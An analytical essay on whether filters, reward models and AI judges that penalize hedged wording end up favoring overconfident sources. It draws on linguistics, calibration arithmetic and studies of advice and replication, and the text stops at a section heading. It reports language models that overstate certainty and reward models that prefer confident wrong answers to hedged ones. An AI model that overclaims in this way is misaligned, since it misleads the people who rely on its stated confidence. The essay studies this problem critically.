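# Do filters that penalize hedging favor overconfident sources?

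## Hedges, calibration and the filters that text passes through

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "I think". "X may cause Y" is a hedged version of "X causes Y". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that other software has already scored, and when they search the web, they read pages that other software has ranked. Which should scoring software rate higher, "X may cause Y" or "X causes Y"?

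Whether a claim should be hedged depends on the evidence behind it, which the sentence alone doesn't show. If a dozen good trials show that X causes Y, the flat sentence is more useful, and the hedged one understates the evidence. But if the evidence is a single small survey, the hedged sentence is accurate and the flat one overclaims. Scoring software often has access only to the wording. A hedging penalty is any reduction in a text's score, weight or chance of selection because of its hedges. Such penalties may remove hedges from the evidence pool, the texts that a model trains on or reads while answering, and leave it sounding more certain than the research supports.

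### Hedges, boosters and flat claims

A booster is a word or phrase that strengthens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "clearly" or "definitely". A claim with neither a hedge nor a booster is a flat claim. Hedges and boosters are epistemic markers, a class that also includes phrases that name a claim's source, such as "according to the ministry".

Readers tend to treat a claim with no hedge much like a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people played a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI helper called Marvin. They saw only the opening words of Marvin's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a booster, and also when it had no marker, as in "The answer is". When it contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about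 90% of the time. In this setting, deleting a hedge raised reliance about as much as replacing it with a booster. The sample is small, though, and people expect a computer to know capital cities.

The linguistic term "hedge" goes back at least to George Lakoff's 1972 conference paper *Hedges*. Lakoff was arguing with logicians, who had mostly assumed that a declarative sentence is either true or false. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. Robins ranked highest, followed by eagles, then chickens and ducks, then penguins, and bats hardly counted as birds at all. Lakoff concluded that "a penguin is a bird" is true to a degree. He described these degrees using Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some extent between 0 and 1. For example, a man of five foot seven might be tall to degree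 0.3 and one of five foot eleven to degree 0.8.

In the journal version of the paper (Lakoff 1973), hedges are words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Each changes degrees of category membership in a specific way. "Sort of" raises the low and middling values and reduces the top ones to zero, so "a chicken is sort of a bird" sounds about right and "a robin is sort of a bird" sounds false. Other hedges select which criteria count. On Lakoff's account, Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker because he met the definition, but not "strictly speaking", because he lacked the religious and ethical views that usually go with it.

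This class is broader than the one in use today. Lakoff's list includes "very" and "really", which most people would now call boosters or intensifiers. It omits "I think". Phrases like it come up only near the end, where Lakoff credits the linguist Robin Lakoff with observing that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is a hedged assertion.

Ten years later, Prince, Frader and Bosk turned that difference into a classification in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (1982), a study of doctors in a pediatric intensive-care unit. The introduction to the essay collection *Hedging* gives their two terms with an example of each. An approximator changes the content of the claim, as in "his feet were sort of blue". A shield shows how committed the speaker is to the claim without changing its content, as in "I think his feet were blue".

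The difference between approximators and shields matters to anyone who scores or edits text. Deleting an approximator can make a true sentence false. If 204 people fell ill, "roughly 200 people fell ill" is true, but "200 people fell ill" is, taken exactly, false. Deleting a shield leaves the claim about the world unchanged but commits the writer to it more strongly. In practice, the two are not always easy to separate. The linguist John Skelton objected that the division holds up only in the abstract, and the introduction to *Hedging* agrees, adding that no word is a hedge in itself and that nobody can therefore draw up a complete list. Hedges in scientific prose also have uses other than expressing doubt. Most of the hedges discussed below, though, are shields or words that act like them, especially "may".

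### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. The overconfidence gap is average stated confidence minus the share of claims that are true.

Three hypothetical writers make twenty claims each. Writer A says ten are "almost certainly" true, meaning 90%, and ten are "probably" true, meaning 70%. Nine of the first ten and seven of the second ten are true. Writer B makes the same claims on the same evidence but states them all flatly, and in this example readers take a flat claim to mean 95%. Writer C uses A's wording, but eight claims in each group are true.

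| Writer | Average stated confidence | Share true | Overconfidence gap | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 15 points |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 | 10 points |

The last column gives the expected calibration error because the overconfidence gap hides C's errors. C's "almost certainly" claims come true too rarely and its "probably" claims too often, and the two errors cancel in the gap. Expected calibration error, a standard measure in machine learning, avoids this by grouping claims by stated confidence and averaging the size of the mismatch in each group, weighted by the number of claims. A source can therefore be badly calibrated with a gap of zero, but a large positive gap rules out good calibration and is the quantity to watch when software favors flat wording. B makes no false claim that A does not also make, so the fifteen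 points come entirely from style.

The 95% in the example is an assumption, and real prose always requires a similar one. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give lower and upper bounds for how confident an AI's answer sounded. The English speakers' ranges averaged about 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the least confident phrases than speakers of the other five languages did. Any overconfidence gap computed from words is subject to the same imprecision, so a gap of two or three points in hedged prose means little.

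*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately measures factuality (whether a claim is true), expressed certainty (how sure its author sounds) and calibration (whether that sureness is justified). Expressed certainty depends only on the wording. Calibration depends on how the wording relates to the evidence or to a track record, so a single outcome seldom reveals it. For example, someone who says "it will definitely land heads" before a fair toss is overconfident even if the coin lands heads, and a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry.

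Software can measure how certain a statement sounds without checking whether it is true. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge, a language model that grades other texts, to rate how assertive a statement sounds from 0 to 1. "This is certainly the case" must score higher than "This might be the case", regardless of what "this" refers to. The measurement itself is harmless, but it becomes a hedging penalty when someone rewards high ratings without also checking the facts.

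Zhou and colleagues also put multiple-choice exam questions to nine language models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude, and sorted the answers by epistemic marker. Answers with boosters such as "I'm certain" were correct 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the markers carried some information. But if "I'm certain" means anything close to 100%, the answers with boosters were overconfident by more than 40 percentage points. The models date from 2023 and have since been replaced, so the figures illustrate the difference between confidence and accuracy but are weak evidence about current systems.

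### Where text is scored

Developers start with far more web text than they want to use, and many of them run it through a quality classifier, a model that scores documents to decide which enter the training data. The simplest method is to keep only the documents that score above a threshold. Developers can also reweight the data, training on some sources more often than others. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes giving more weight to coding-related text and capping the number of passes over each source. Those choices concern subject matter and repetition, but they could still change how much hedged prose the model is trained on, since programming manuals presumably hedge less than medical journals. A credibility classifier similarly scores how trustworthy a text looks, often to defend against misinformation, and whoever runs it can remove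 low-scoring texts, label them or show them to fewer people.

Developers use reward models and AI judges after a model has been trained on documents. A reward model is trained on preferences between answers, and its scores are used to train another model. In outline, the model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model or judge scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage changes how the model writes without removing any documents from its training data.

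Even a small penalty for hedging can affect training when answers are scored against each other. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that scores each answer relative to the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If two answers are equally good and a judge takes a little off one for saying "I might be wrong", the hedged answer falls below the average, the unhedged one rises above it, and training pushes them in opposite directions. Such penalties can have the most effect where no answer key exists. For reasoning tasks with checkable solutions, Moonshot trained its later model, Kimi K2.5, with rule-based rewards on the outcome, so tone should matter less there.

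Search and citation work on a shorter timescale. When a chatbot answers from the web, a search system finds candidate pages, ranks them and passes a few to the model, which uses some of those and cites fewer still. A page that isn't passed on stays online but contributes nothing to that answer. Among the pages the model receives, position and citation affect how much influence each one has. A hedging penalty could enter through the ranking or through the model's choice of which passage to quote, and the two would be hard to tell apart from the outside.

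Unlike the other filters, rewriting can remove hedges without scoring the text. A model that summarizes, simplifies or paraphrases a text can change the wording but is supposed to keep the meaning, and hedges are part of the meaning. Belem and colleagues call a change in how sure a text sounds "certainty distortion". In one of their examples, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation, among others, for extra space behind the breastbone, but a paraphrase by a small open model, Qwen3, attributed the space to the disease. In their rewriting tests, most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it. Rewriting also happens long before any reader asks a question. Moonshot, for example, rephrased part of the training text for Kimi K2 to get more use out of it, and any distortion at that stage would enter the evidence pool.

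### Written penalties and learned penalties

Some penalties for hedging are rules written by people. The appendix of the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes the rubrics, or grading instructions, used to score open-ended answers during training. Under "Limitations", it says the rules prohibit explicit disclaimers and hedging language, such as "I might be wrong". The list of rules printed just above bans opening compliments and passages in which the model explains why its own answer is good, but it does not include the ban on hedging. Moonshot's researchers warn that the model may "occasionally overstate certainty" where caution would suit the question better. They attribute part of the problem to a rule that rewards a single, direct answer when a user asks for a recommendation, even though that rule does not mention hedging.

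In the successor's report, Moonshot names several qualities for its reward models, including helpfulness, relevance, an appropriate level of detail and strict instruction following. Hedging is not among them, but the list only gives examples, so the omission does not show that Moonshot dropped the ban.

Other written rules are narrower. *GANDR* (2026), a research system that drafts and audits legal answers, inherits a rubric that marks down "it depends" when no sub-conclusion follows, on the grounds that a checker needs a definite holding to check. "It depends on whether the tenant gave notice, and if so the claim fails" would presumably pass. The system uses the rubric only to help phrase rewrite requests, not to calculate its headline accuracy figures. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, uses a formula that cuts the reward by roughly a tenth for each hedge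 beyond a permitted number.

Rules can also reward hedging. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a project on training medical models with rubrics, a user in one test case asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses ten points if it calls the tea as effective as antidepressants, and gains seven if it discusses the clinical trials while preserving the uncertainty about their results. Whether a written rubric favors or penalizes hedges depends on what its designers put in it.

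None of these rules belongs to a safety filter, software that blocks harmful requests or answers in a deployed product. Kimi K2's ban is a training reward, so it isn't evidence that any deployed safety filter has an explicit rule against hedging.

A reward model can learn to penalize hedging without anyone intending it or writing a rule. Developers usually train the model on pairs of answers in which a person or an AI judge has picked the better one, adjusting it until it scores the picked answer higher. If raters tend to pick the unhedged answer when the content is equal, the model learns to give lower scores to answers with phrases like "I'm not sure". Researchers detect this penalty by scoring the same answer with and without the hedge.

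*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test of that kind, which put phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" in front of answers. It says an unbiased reward model should score a correct direct answer at least as high as a correct hedged one, which should score at least as high as a wrong hedged one, with the wrong direct answer at the bottom. This standard allows some penalty for hedging a correct answer, but the penalty should not exceed the one for being wrong, and a wrong answer should not score higher for sounding sure. Every reward model in the test significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when only the correct answer was hedged.

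A company can fix a written penalty on hedging by editing the rubric, provided someone has noticed what the rubric does. People can detect a learned penalty only by measuring it, and fixing it requires different training data or a change to the model. A written penalty can also become a learned one. If an AI judge follows a written ban on hedging, a reward model trained on the judge's preferences will learn the ban without being given its text.

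### Three positions

People who accept these definitions can still disagree about how a filter should treat "X may cause Y". One view is that penalizing hedges selects overconfident sources, because careful writers, unlike careless ones, hedge when their evidence is weak. The opposing view is that hedged claims deserve a penalty, because they are less informative and because a writer, or a model in training, can use hedges to avoid being wrong. A third view is that hedge words are too ambiguous to score, since a writer can use "may" to express doubt or just to be polite.

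## The argument that penalizing hedges selects overconfident sources

If careful writers hedge more than careless ones, a filter that drops hedged claims leaves text that comes disproportionately from careless writers, even if nobody wants overconfident text. The size of the effect depends on how often hedged and unhedged claims turn out to be true.

### A worked example

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 claims, half from calibrated writers and half from overconfident ones. In each half, 250 claims rest on strong evidence, and 90% of those are true. The other 250 rest on weak evidence, and 60% of those are true. The two groups are equally knowledgeable and differ only in style. Calibrated writers hedge their weakly supported claims, while overconfident writers hedge nothing. Readers give a flat claim a 90% chance of being true and a hedged claim a 60% chance, which is exactly right for the calibrated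 writers.

Before any filtering, 75% of the claims are true. Three quarters of all claims are stated flatly and one quarter are hedged, so average stated confidence is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%, and the overconfidence gap is 7.5 points. The entire gap comes from the overconfident writers' 250 weak claims, which readers believe with 90% confidence but which are true 60% of the time.

Now a filter drops every hedged claim. Of the 750 that remain, 600 are true, so accuracy rises to 80%. But all the remaining claims sound 90% sure, so the gap between confidence and accuracy rises to 10 points, and the overconfident writers' share of the pool grows from one half to two thirds. The filter adds no false claims, but the same 250 overclaimed statements make up a larger share of the pool once the honest hedges are removed. A developer who measured only accuracy would conclude that the filter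 works and miss the increase in overconfidence.

| Pool | Share true | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | Share from overconfident writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points | 50% |
| Hedged claims at half weight | 77.1% | 85.7% | 8.6 points | 57% |
| Hedged claims dropped | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 67% |
| Calibrated writers stop hedging | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 50% |

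In the last row, the calibrated writers notice the penalty and drop their hedges, so the filter has nothing to remove. Accuracy falls back to 75%, readers hold every claim with 90% confidence, and the gap reaches 15 points, twice what it was at the start. Selection accounts for 2.5 points of that increase and the change in the writers' behavior for the other 5.

Like writers whose hedges are penalized, a language model in training shifts its wording toward whatever scores well. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that chatbots overclaim because they learned this penalty from human raters. The paper is conceptual and offers no new measurements of raters, but one of its examples illustrates the result. A model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, so its internal estimates are accurate. Yet it words every answer as "The answer is X". Readers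 who take flat claims as 90% sure would be overconfident by 20 points.

### When the gap widens

The example depends on its numbers, but the condition behind it is general. Let *h* be the share of the pool that is hedged, *H* the overconfidence gap among hedged claims and *F* the gap among flat claims. The gap for the whole pool is the weighted average of the two:

gap before filtering = *hH* + (1 − *h*)*F*

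Once the hedged claims are gone, only *F* remains. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in the gap = *F* − [*hH* + (1 − *h*)*F*] = *h*(*F* − *H*)

Removing hedged claims therefore widens the overall gap exactly when the gap for hedged claims is smaller than the gap for flat claims. In the example, *h* is 0.25, *F* is 10 points and *H* is zero, so the overall gap widens by 2.5 points. Giving hedged claims less weight changes the overall gap in the same direction, but by a smaller amount.

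The condition does not depend on accuracy. In the example, hedged claims are true less often than flat ones, 60% against 80%, and dropping them still makes the pool more overconfident. Defenders of a hedging penalty who argue that hedged claims are less reliable give a good reason to expect higher accuracy. To answer the argument about overconfidence, they would have to show that hedged claims are less reliable than their hedges suggest.

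That may well be true, and if so, the argument fails. Suppose that only 30% of the hedged claims are true, while readers still take them as 60% sure and all else stays the same. The hedged claims now have a gap of 30 points, and the whole pool has a gap of 15 points. Dropping the hedged claims reduces the pool's gap to 10 points. In this example, the filter narrows the gap if fewer than half of the hedged claims are true and widens it if more than half are. Whether hedged claims in real text are that unreliable is an empirical question, and people who favor a penalty suspect that many are.

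The argument also fails if there are no overconfident writers. If calibrated writers supply all 1,000 claims, the filter leaves 500 flat claims. Readers are 90% confident in each, and 90% are true, so the gap is zero, as it was before filtering. The filter still discards 500 tentative claims, 300 of which are true, but it doesn't distort readers' confidence in the rest.

Between these cases, selection alone often has only a small effect. When the evidence is split evenly between strong and weak, as in the example, dropping hedged claims widens the gap by at most about 2.6 points, which happens when overconfident writers supply about 41% of the claims. A change that small would be hard to detect in real prose because confidence can't be read precisely from words. The effect is larger where most evidence is weak. If 80% of each group's claims rest on weak evidence, dropping the hedged ones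 raises the gap from 12 points to 20, and overconfident writers supply five sixths of the claims that remain. A hedging penalty should therefore do the most damage in young or difficult fields, where careful writers hedge most of what they write.

### Random error and the optimizer's curse

Most writers are overconfident in some claims and underconfident in others, rather than consistently calibrated or consistently overconfident. Even if these errors average out to zero, the claims that pass a filter against hedging can be overconfident overall.

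Writer C in the earlier table is an example. C's claims were 80% true whether C called them 90% or 70% sure. If a filter drops the 70% claims, the remaining ones sound 90% sure but are 80% true, so C appears overconfident by 10 points. This happens because the hedged claims had a gap of minus 10, and that underconfidence had balanced the overconfidence in the rest.

Psychologists know a closely related problem as regression toward the mean. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) model a student who has just finished a quiz and doesn't yet know the score. The student has a prior expectation from before the quiz and a gut feeling afterward, which is right on average but noisy. By Bayes's rule, the best estimate lies between the two:

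expected score = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × gut feeling

where α is between 0 and 1 and grows with the noise in the gut feeling. Say the student expected 5 out of 10 and α is 0.4. If the quiz was hard and the true score is 2, the student's estimate will on average be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, which is too high. If the quiz was easy and the true score is 9, the average estimate will be 7.4, which is too low. A researcher who compared estimates with scores would find overconfidence on hard quizzes and underconfidence on easy ones, though the student reasoned correctly both times.

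Sorting claims by how confident they sound tends to put upward errors among the flat claims and downward errors among the hedged ones, so *F* exceeds *H* and filtering widens the gap. But hedged claims are probably also about harder questions, and people overestimate their performance most on hard tasks, which raises *H*. Regression effects alone therefore don't determine whether *F* or *H* is larger. They also complicate measurement, because a filter that changes the mix of easy and hard questions will change the gap for reasons unrelated to the writers' candor.

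Decision analysts call a stronger version of the first effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates will, on average, be disappointed, because that estimate is likely to be too high. The disappointment grows with the number of options. Suppose a search system chooses among pages whose authors all write like C. Each page's claim is 80% likely to be true and is equally likely to be stated with 90% or 70% confidence, so no author is overconfident on average. For a page picked at random, the expected gap between stated confidence and accuracy is zero. If the system picks the more confident of two pages, the expected gap is 5 points, and if it picks the most confident of five, the gap is 9.4 points.

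The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse is to adjust each estimate toward a prior expectation before comparing the estimates, as the student does with the gut feeling. If writers already do this, the filter doesn't make their remaining claims overconfident, because 90% of the claims they call 90% sure are true no matter which other claims the filter removes.

### Whether readers can correct for the filter

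A reader who knows about the filter can apply a similar discount. In the worked example, flat claims are true 80% of the time after filtering, so an informed reader could give them 80% credence instead of 90%, which would reduce the overconfidence gap to zero.

This reply is correct about the average, but the reader still can't tell strong claims from weak ones. The filtered pool contains 500 claims that are 90% likely to be true and 250 that are 60% likely, all worded alike. A doctor who wants to act only on claims that are at least 75% likely to be true would act on all 750, including the 250 that fall short.

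The Brier score measures this loss. It is the squared difference between the probability a reader assigns to a claim and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), averaged over all claims, so lower is better. A reader who assigns 90% to every claim in the filtered pool scores 0.17. Discounting to 80% improves the score to 0.16. A reader who could tell strong evidence from weak would score 0.14, so the discount removes only a third of the avoidable error.

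Even before the filter ran, the overconfident writers' weak claims looked just like strong ones, but a reader of the unfiltered pool could see which sources ever hedged. In this example, unhedged claims are 90% reliable when their source hedges some of its other claims and 75% reliable when it never hedges. Once the hedges are gone, every source appears never to hedge, and the reader loses that clue. If the calibrated writers respond by dropping their hedges, the problem gets worse. Readers could still correct the average by discounting every claim to 75%, but nothing in the wording would separate the 500 strong claims from the 500 weak ones.

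The right discount also depends on the mix of writers, which a reader seldom knows. If none of the writers were overconfident, a reader who applied the 80% rule would be 10 points underconfident.

### Advisers competing to sell advice

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports three experiments in which volunteers tried to sell advice. In the first, advisers competed for buyers, and in the second, each adviser was paired with one customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In the third experiment, competition still led to overconfidence when the advisers differed in quality.

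Moore had presented the work at a conference in 2009, and two accounts from that year describe the task. Volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs, and before each guess they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. In *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, Ariely (2009) explains that a cautious adviser might put a 70% chance on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on each adjacent range, while a confident one put 100% on a single range. Buyers saw the percentages but not the corresponding weights, so they had to choose based on confidence and what they remembered of each adviser's record. They favored the confident advisers, and over the rounds the advice became more precise without becoming more accurate.

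*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a New Scientist report reposted on Crossing Wall Street, adds that there were eight rounds and that in the later ones buyers held past errors against advisers, though their preference for confidence more than outweighed this. The escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser's advice.

The buyers resemble a filter that scores wording, and the advisers' growing precision resembles the last row of the table, in which writers change their style but know no more than before. The contrast with the single adviser suggests that comparison matters as well as reward, which is relevant to training methods that score each answer against other answers to the same prompt, as Moonshot's does for Kimi K2. The parallel has limits, though. The buyers had reason to use confidence as a guide because, as Moore noted at the conference,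 precision and expertise often go together.

Earlier work had found the same preference without a market. Wake Forest University (2001) described experiments in which students judged fictional financial advisers by their forecasts for 24 fictional stocks. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

Whether confidence makes a source more influential depends heavily on whether anyone checks the facts. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people, mostly students, to make estimates from five photographs with advice from a fictional adviser. Some advisers claimed 95% confidence on average and others 30%. Advisers at each confidence level were either always right or always wrong. One group of participants learned after each guess how accurate the advice had been, a second group never did, and a third could give up a lottery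 ticket to find out. The researchers measured influence as how far people moved from their first estimate toward the adviser's, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

Participants who got no feedback moved 0.93 of the way toward confident advisers and 0.60 toward hesitant ones, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference. Those who got free feedback moved 0.82 of the way toward accurate advisers and 0.53 toward inaccurate ones, and confidence had no significant effect. Those who had to pay for feedback behaved more like the group without it. Confidence also discouraged checking, as 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

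A filter that uses only wording is in the same position as the group without feedback. These results suggest that information about accuracy would correct the preference for confident sources, since people who got feedback stopped rewarding confidence for its own sake.

Removing the reward may not be enough to make human advisers more modest, however. Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021) found, across four experiments and a survey of professionals, that advisers expressed more overconfidence than people making the same judgments privately, even after recipients had punished them for it. Advisers inflated their confidence when they expected others to judge their competence and stood to gain from looking competent. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz et al., 2017), 120 advisers received evidence about which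 of two urns held a coin. On average they overstated it, and they did so more when the client was ignoring them than when the client had chosen them.

This supports the argument's assumption that overconfident writers are common, and it suggests that writers whom a filter passes over may respond by claiming more. But it also means that some of the overconfidence in published text would exist without any filter.

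### Prominent experts

Outside the laboratory, the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts in politics, academia, business and journalism for 20 years and analyzed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who organize everything around one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. Hedgehogs made more unequivocal predictions and had worse records than foxes, who filled their speech with qualifiers such as "but", "however" and "although".

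News media filter these experts. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock describes a producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who explains why the status quo will probably continue. The first guest makes better television. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's New Yorker review of the book, quotes Tetlock's finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

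In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). These relationships are real but modest, accounting for about 14% and 8% of the variation. Tetlock notes that cause probably runs both ways, because overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek more attention. Only the preference for quotable experts would be a filter selecting for overconfidence.

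One pair of figures from the same research fits the argument poorly. Tetlock told Shrink Rap Radio that events experts called 90% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, and events they called 70% likely happened more like 50% of the time. Both gaps are 20 points. If a filter kept the 90% forecasts and dropped the 70% ones, *F* would equal *H* and the overconfidence gap would not change, although accuracy would rise. These are round numbers from a conversation, and they average over foxes and hedgehogs. They also come from probabilities that experts gave to a researcher, while the condition concerns the gap for hedged and flat wording in published text. Still, they show that less confident claims can be as overconfident as more confident ones.

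A filter that penalized confidence would have drawbacks too. In the WNYC interview, Tetlock says that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions, even though foxes were more accurate on average. Winston Churchill was right early about Nazi Germany but badly wrong about self-government for India.

### How people receive uncertain advice

People don't seem to dislike all uncertain advice, despite what the studies of competing advisers might suggest, so a filter built on their preferences may not penalize every hedge. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, with 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical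 probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. They also disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people followed advice more often when it came with a confidence interval, a range the adviser expects to contain the answer.

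These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that students hired the overconfident stock adviser, since those advisers also gave likelihoods. The results may differ partly because Moore's buyers chose an adviser before seeing the advice, while Gaertig and Simmons's participants could judge the advice itself. The participants may also have differed in how they think. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was fairly certain.

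If Gaertig and Simmons are right, people penalize some ways of expressing doubt much more than others. A reward model trained on their preferences might mark down "I'm not sure, but X may cause Y" and accept "there is about a 60% chance that X causes Y". The calibrated writers in the worked example could then state the 60% outright instead of dropping their hedges, which would keep them in the pool and leave the gap at 7.5 points.

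## The argument that hedged claims deserve a penalty

People who favor a hedging penalty argue that vague claims are less often right, that nobody can score them when they turn out wrong, and that a system rewarded for avoiding errors will hedge everything. "X may cause Y" commits its writer to almost nothing, so it is much harder to check than "a 60% chance", which can be tested for calibration if the writer has a long enough record.

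### Wording and replication

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, asked whether a paper's wording predicts replication, meaning that the result holds when the study is repeated with new data. They gathered 299 studies, mostly in psychology and some in behavioral economics, that other researchers had tried to replicate under plans filed in advance. Of these attempts, 42% succeeded, which usually meant a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found a similarly low rate in studies from across the social and behavioral sciences, with a median of 49% across 13 definitions of success.

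Herzenstein's team first built a model that predicted whether a study would replicate from its field, keywords, sample size, effect size, p value, citation count and author details. They then added the text in two forms. One was a set of 100 numbers summarizing the words each study used. The other consisted mainly of word counts from LIWC, a set of ready-made word lists that psychologists use to analyze style. They trained each model on about 80% of the studies, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 10,000 random splits.

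Their measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen study that replicated above a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5. Metadata alone gave 0.696, and adding the text describing the study raised this to 0.725, or about three more correct rankings per hundred pairs. The text improved predictions in 70% of the splits. Adding the text of abstracts instead produced no gain (0.675 without it and 0.666 with it), perhaps because journals prescribe how abstracts are written. A filter that read only abstracts would therefore have little evidence for predicting replication.

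To find out which words mattered, the team tested the lists one at a time while controlling for the metadata. A positive coefficient in the table means that a list's words were more common in studies that replicated.

| Word list | Most common words in these studies | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | all, positive, completed, total, accuracy | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Future tense | then, will, may, predicted, expected, might | −0.26 | 0.16 |
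| Positive emotion | positive, value, greater, strong, support, important | −0.43 | 0.18 |
| Reveal | see, revealed, showed, shows | −0.30 | 0.16 |

The first two rows fit the case for a penalty. Studies written with more certainty words replicated more often, and studies with more words from the list that includes "may" and "might" replicated less often. The second association is weak, significant only at the 10% level. Roughly 60 features were tested, so about three would be expected to pass at the 5% level by chance, and about seven passed in total.

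These lists match hedges and boosters only roughly. "All participants completed the task" contains two certainty words and no booster. The future-tense list groups "may" with "will", which commits a writer more strongly, and with "predicted", which often just reports a hypothesis. LIWC's list of tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", is closer to a list of hedges. It is not among the lists that Herzenstein and colleagues linked to either outcome, though they removed some lists before the analysis.

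The other two rows count against penalizing only hedges. Failed studies used more positive, promotional words, such as "strong" and "important", and more verbs such as "showed", which present a result as settled. The association with positive words is also firmer than the one with "may" and "might", so a filter that penalized "may" but not "strong support" would rely on the weaker warning sign.

Vagueness could plausibly cause failure as well as accompany it. Schmalz, Breuer and colleagues (2025), in *Let's talk about language*, point out that a vague hypothesis gives researchers more freedom in how they analyze and interpret their data, which can greatly increase the rate of false positives. "Mood may affect judgment" fits many possible results, so a researcher who tries enough analyses will probably find one. But this problem comes from a vague hypothesis at the start of the research, and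 the final paper can still report the lucky result without hedging.

### Wording and fraud

Fabricated research is a harsher test because the author knows the findings are false. In *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, Markowitz and Hancock (2014) compared 24 fraudulent papers by the social psychologist Diederik Stapel with 25 of his genuine ones. When Stapel invented data, he used more certainty terms (0.49% of words, against 0.34%), more amplifiers such as "extreme" and "profoundly", and fewer diminishers such as "somewhat" (0.12%, against 0.16%). His use of "could", "would" and "should" was nearly the same in both. A filter that penalized diminishers would have slightly favored the fraudulent papers.

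The Stapel evidence comes from only one author, and the "certainty" category needs careful interpretation because it is named "Detailed" in the software and includes words like "precise". Markowitz and Hancock later studied papers by many authors that journals had retracted for data fraud, and found that these scored higher on an "obfuscation index". According to Stanford News (2015), the index combines causal terms, abstract language, jargon, positive emotion terms and ease of reading. The higher scores are evidence that fraudulent papers are harder to follow, but the index does not count hedges.

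A larger study that did measure certainty found the opposite pattern to the one in Stapel's papers. Dehdarirad and Schirone (2023), in *Use of positive terms and certainty language in retracted and non-retracted articles*, paired 331 biochemistry papers retracted for misconduct with 331 others from the same journals, years and topics. Software rated how certain the sentences reporting findings sounded. Retracted papers had 15% lower odds of language expressing certainty (confidence interval 4% to 24%). They also used fewer positive terms, unlike the failed studies in Herzenstein's sample. *Psychology of Scientific Fraud*, a student thesis comparing 88 papers, found no significant difference in certainty.

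These studies don't give a filter a reliable way to detect fraud from hedging. Tentative wording was associated with misconduct in recent biochemistry papers, but Stapel hedged less in his fraudulent papers than in his genuine ones. The link between tentative wording and failed replication better supports a penalty, but it is small and comes from one area of science.

### Claims that no outcome refutes

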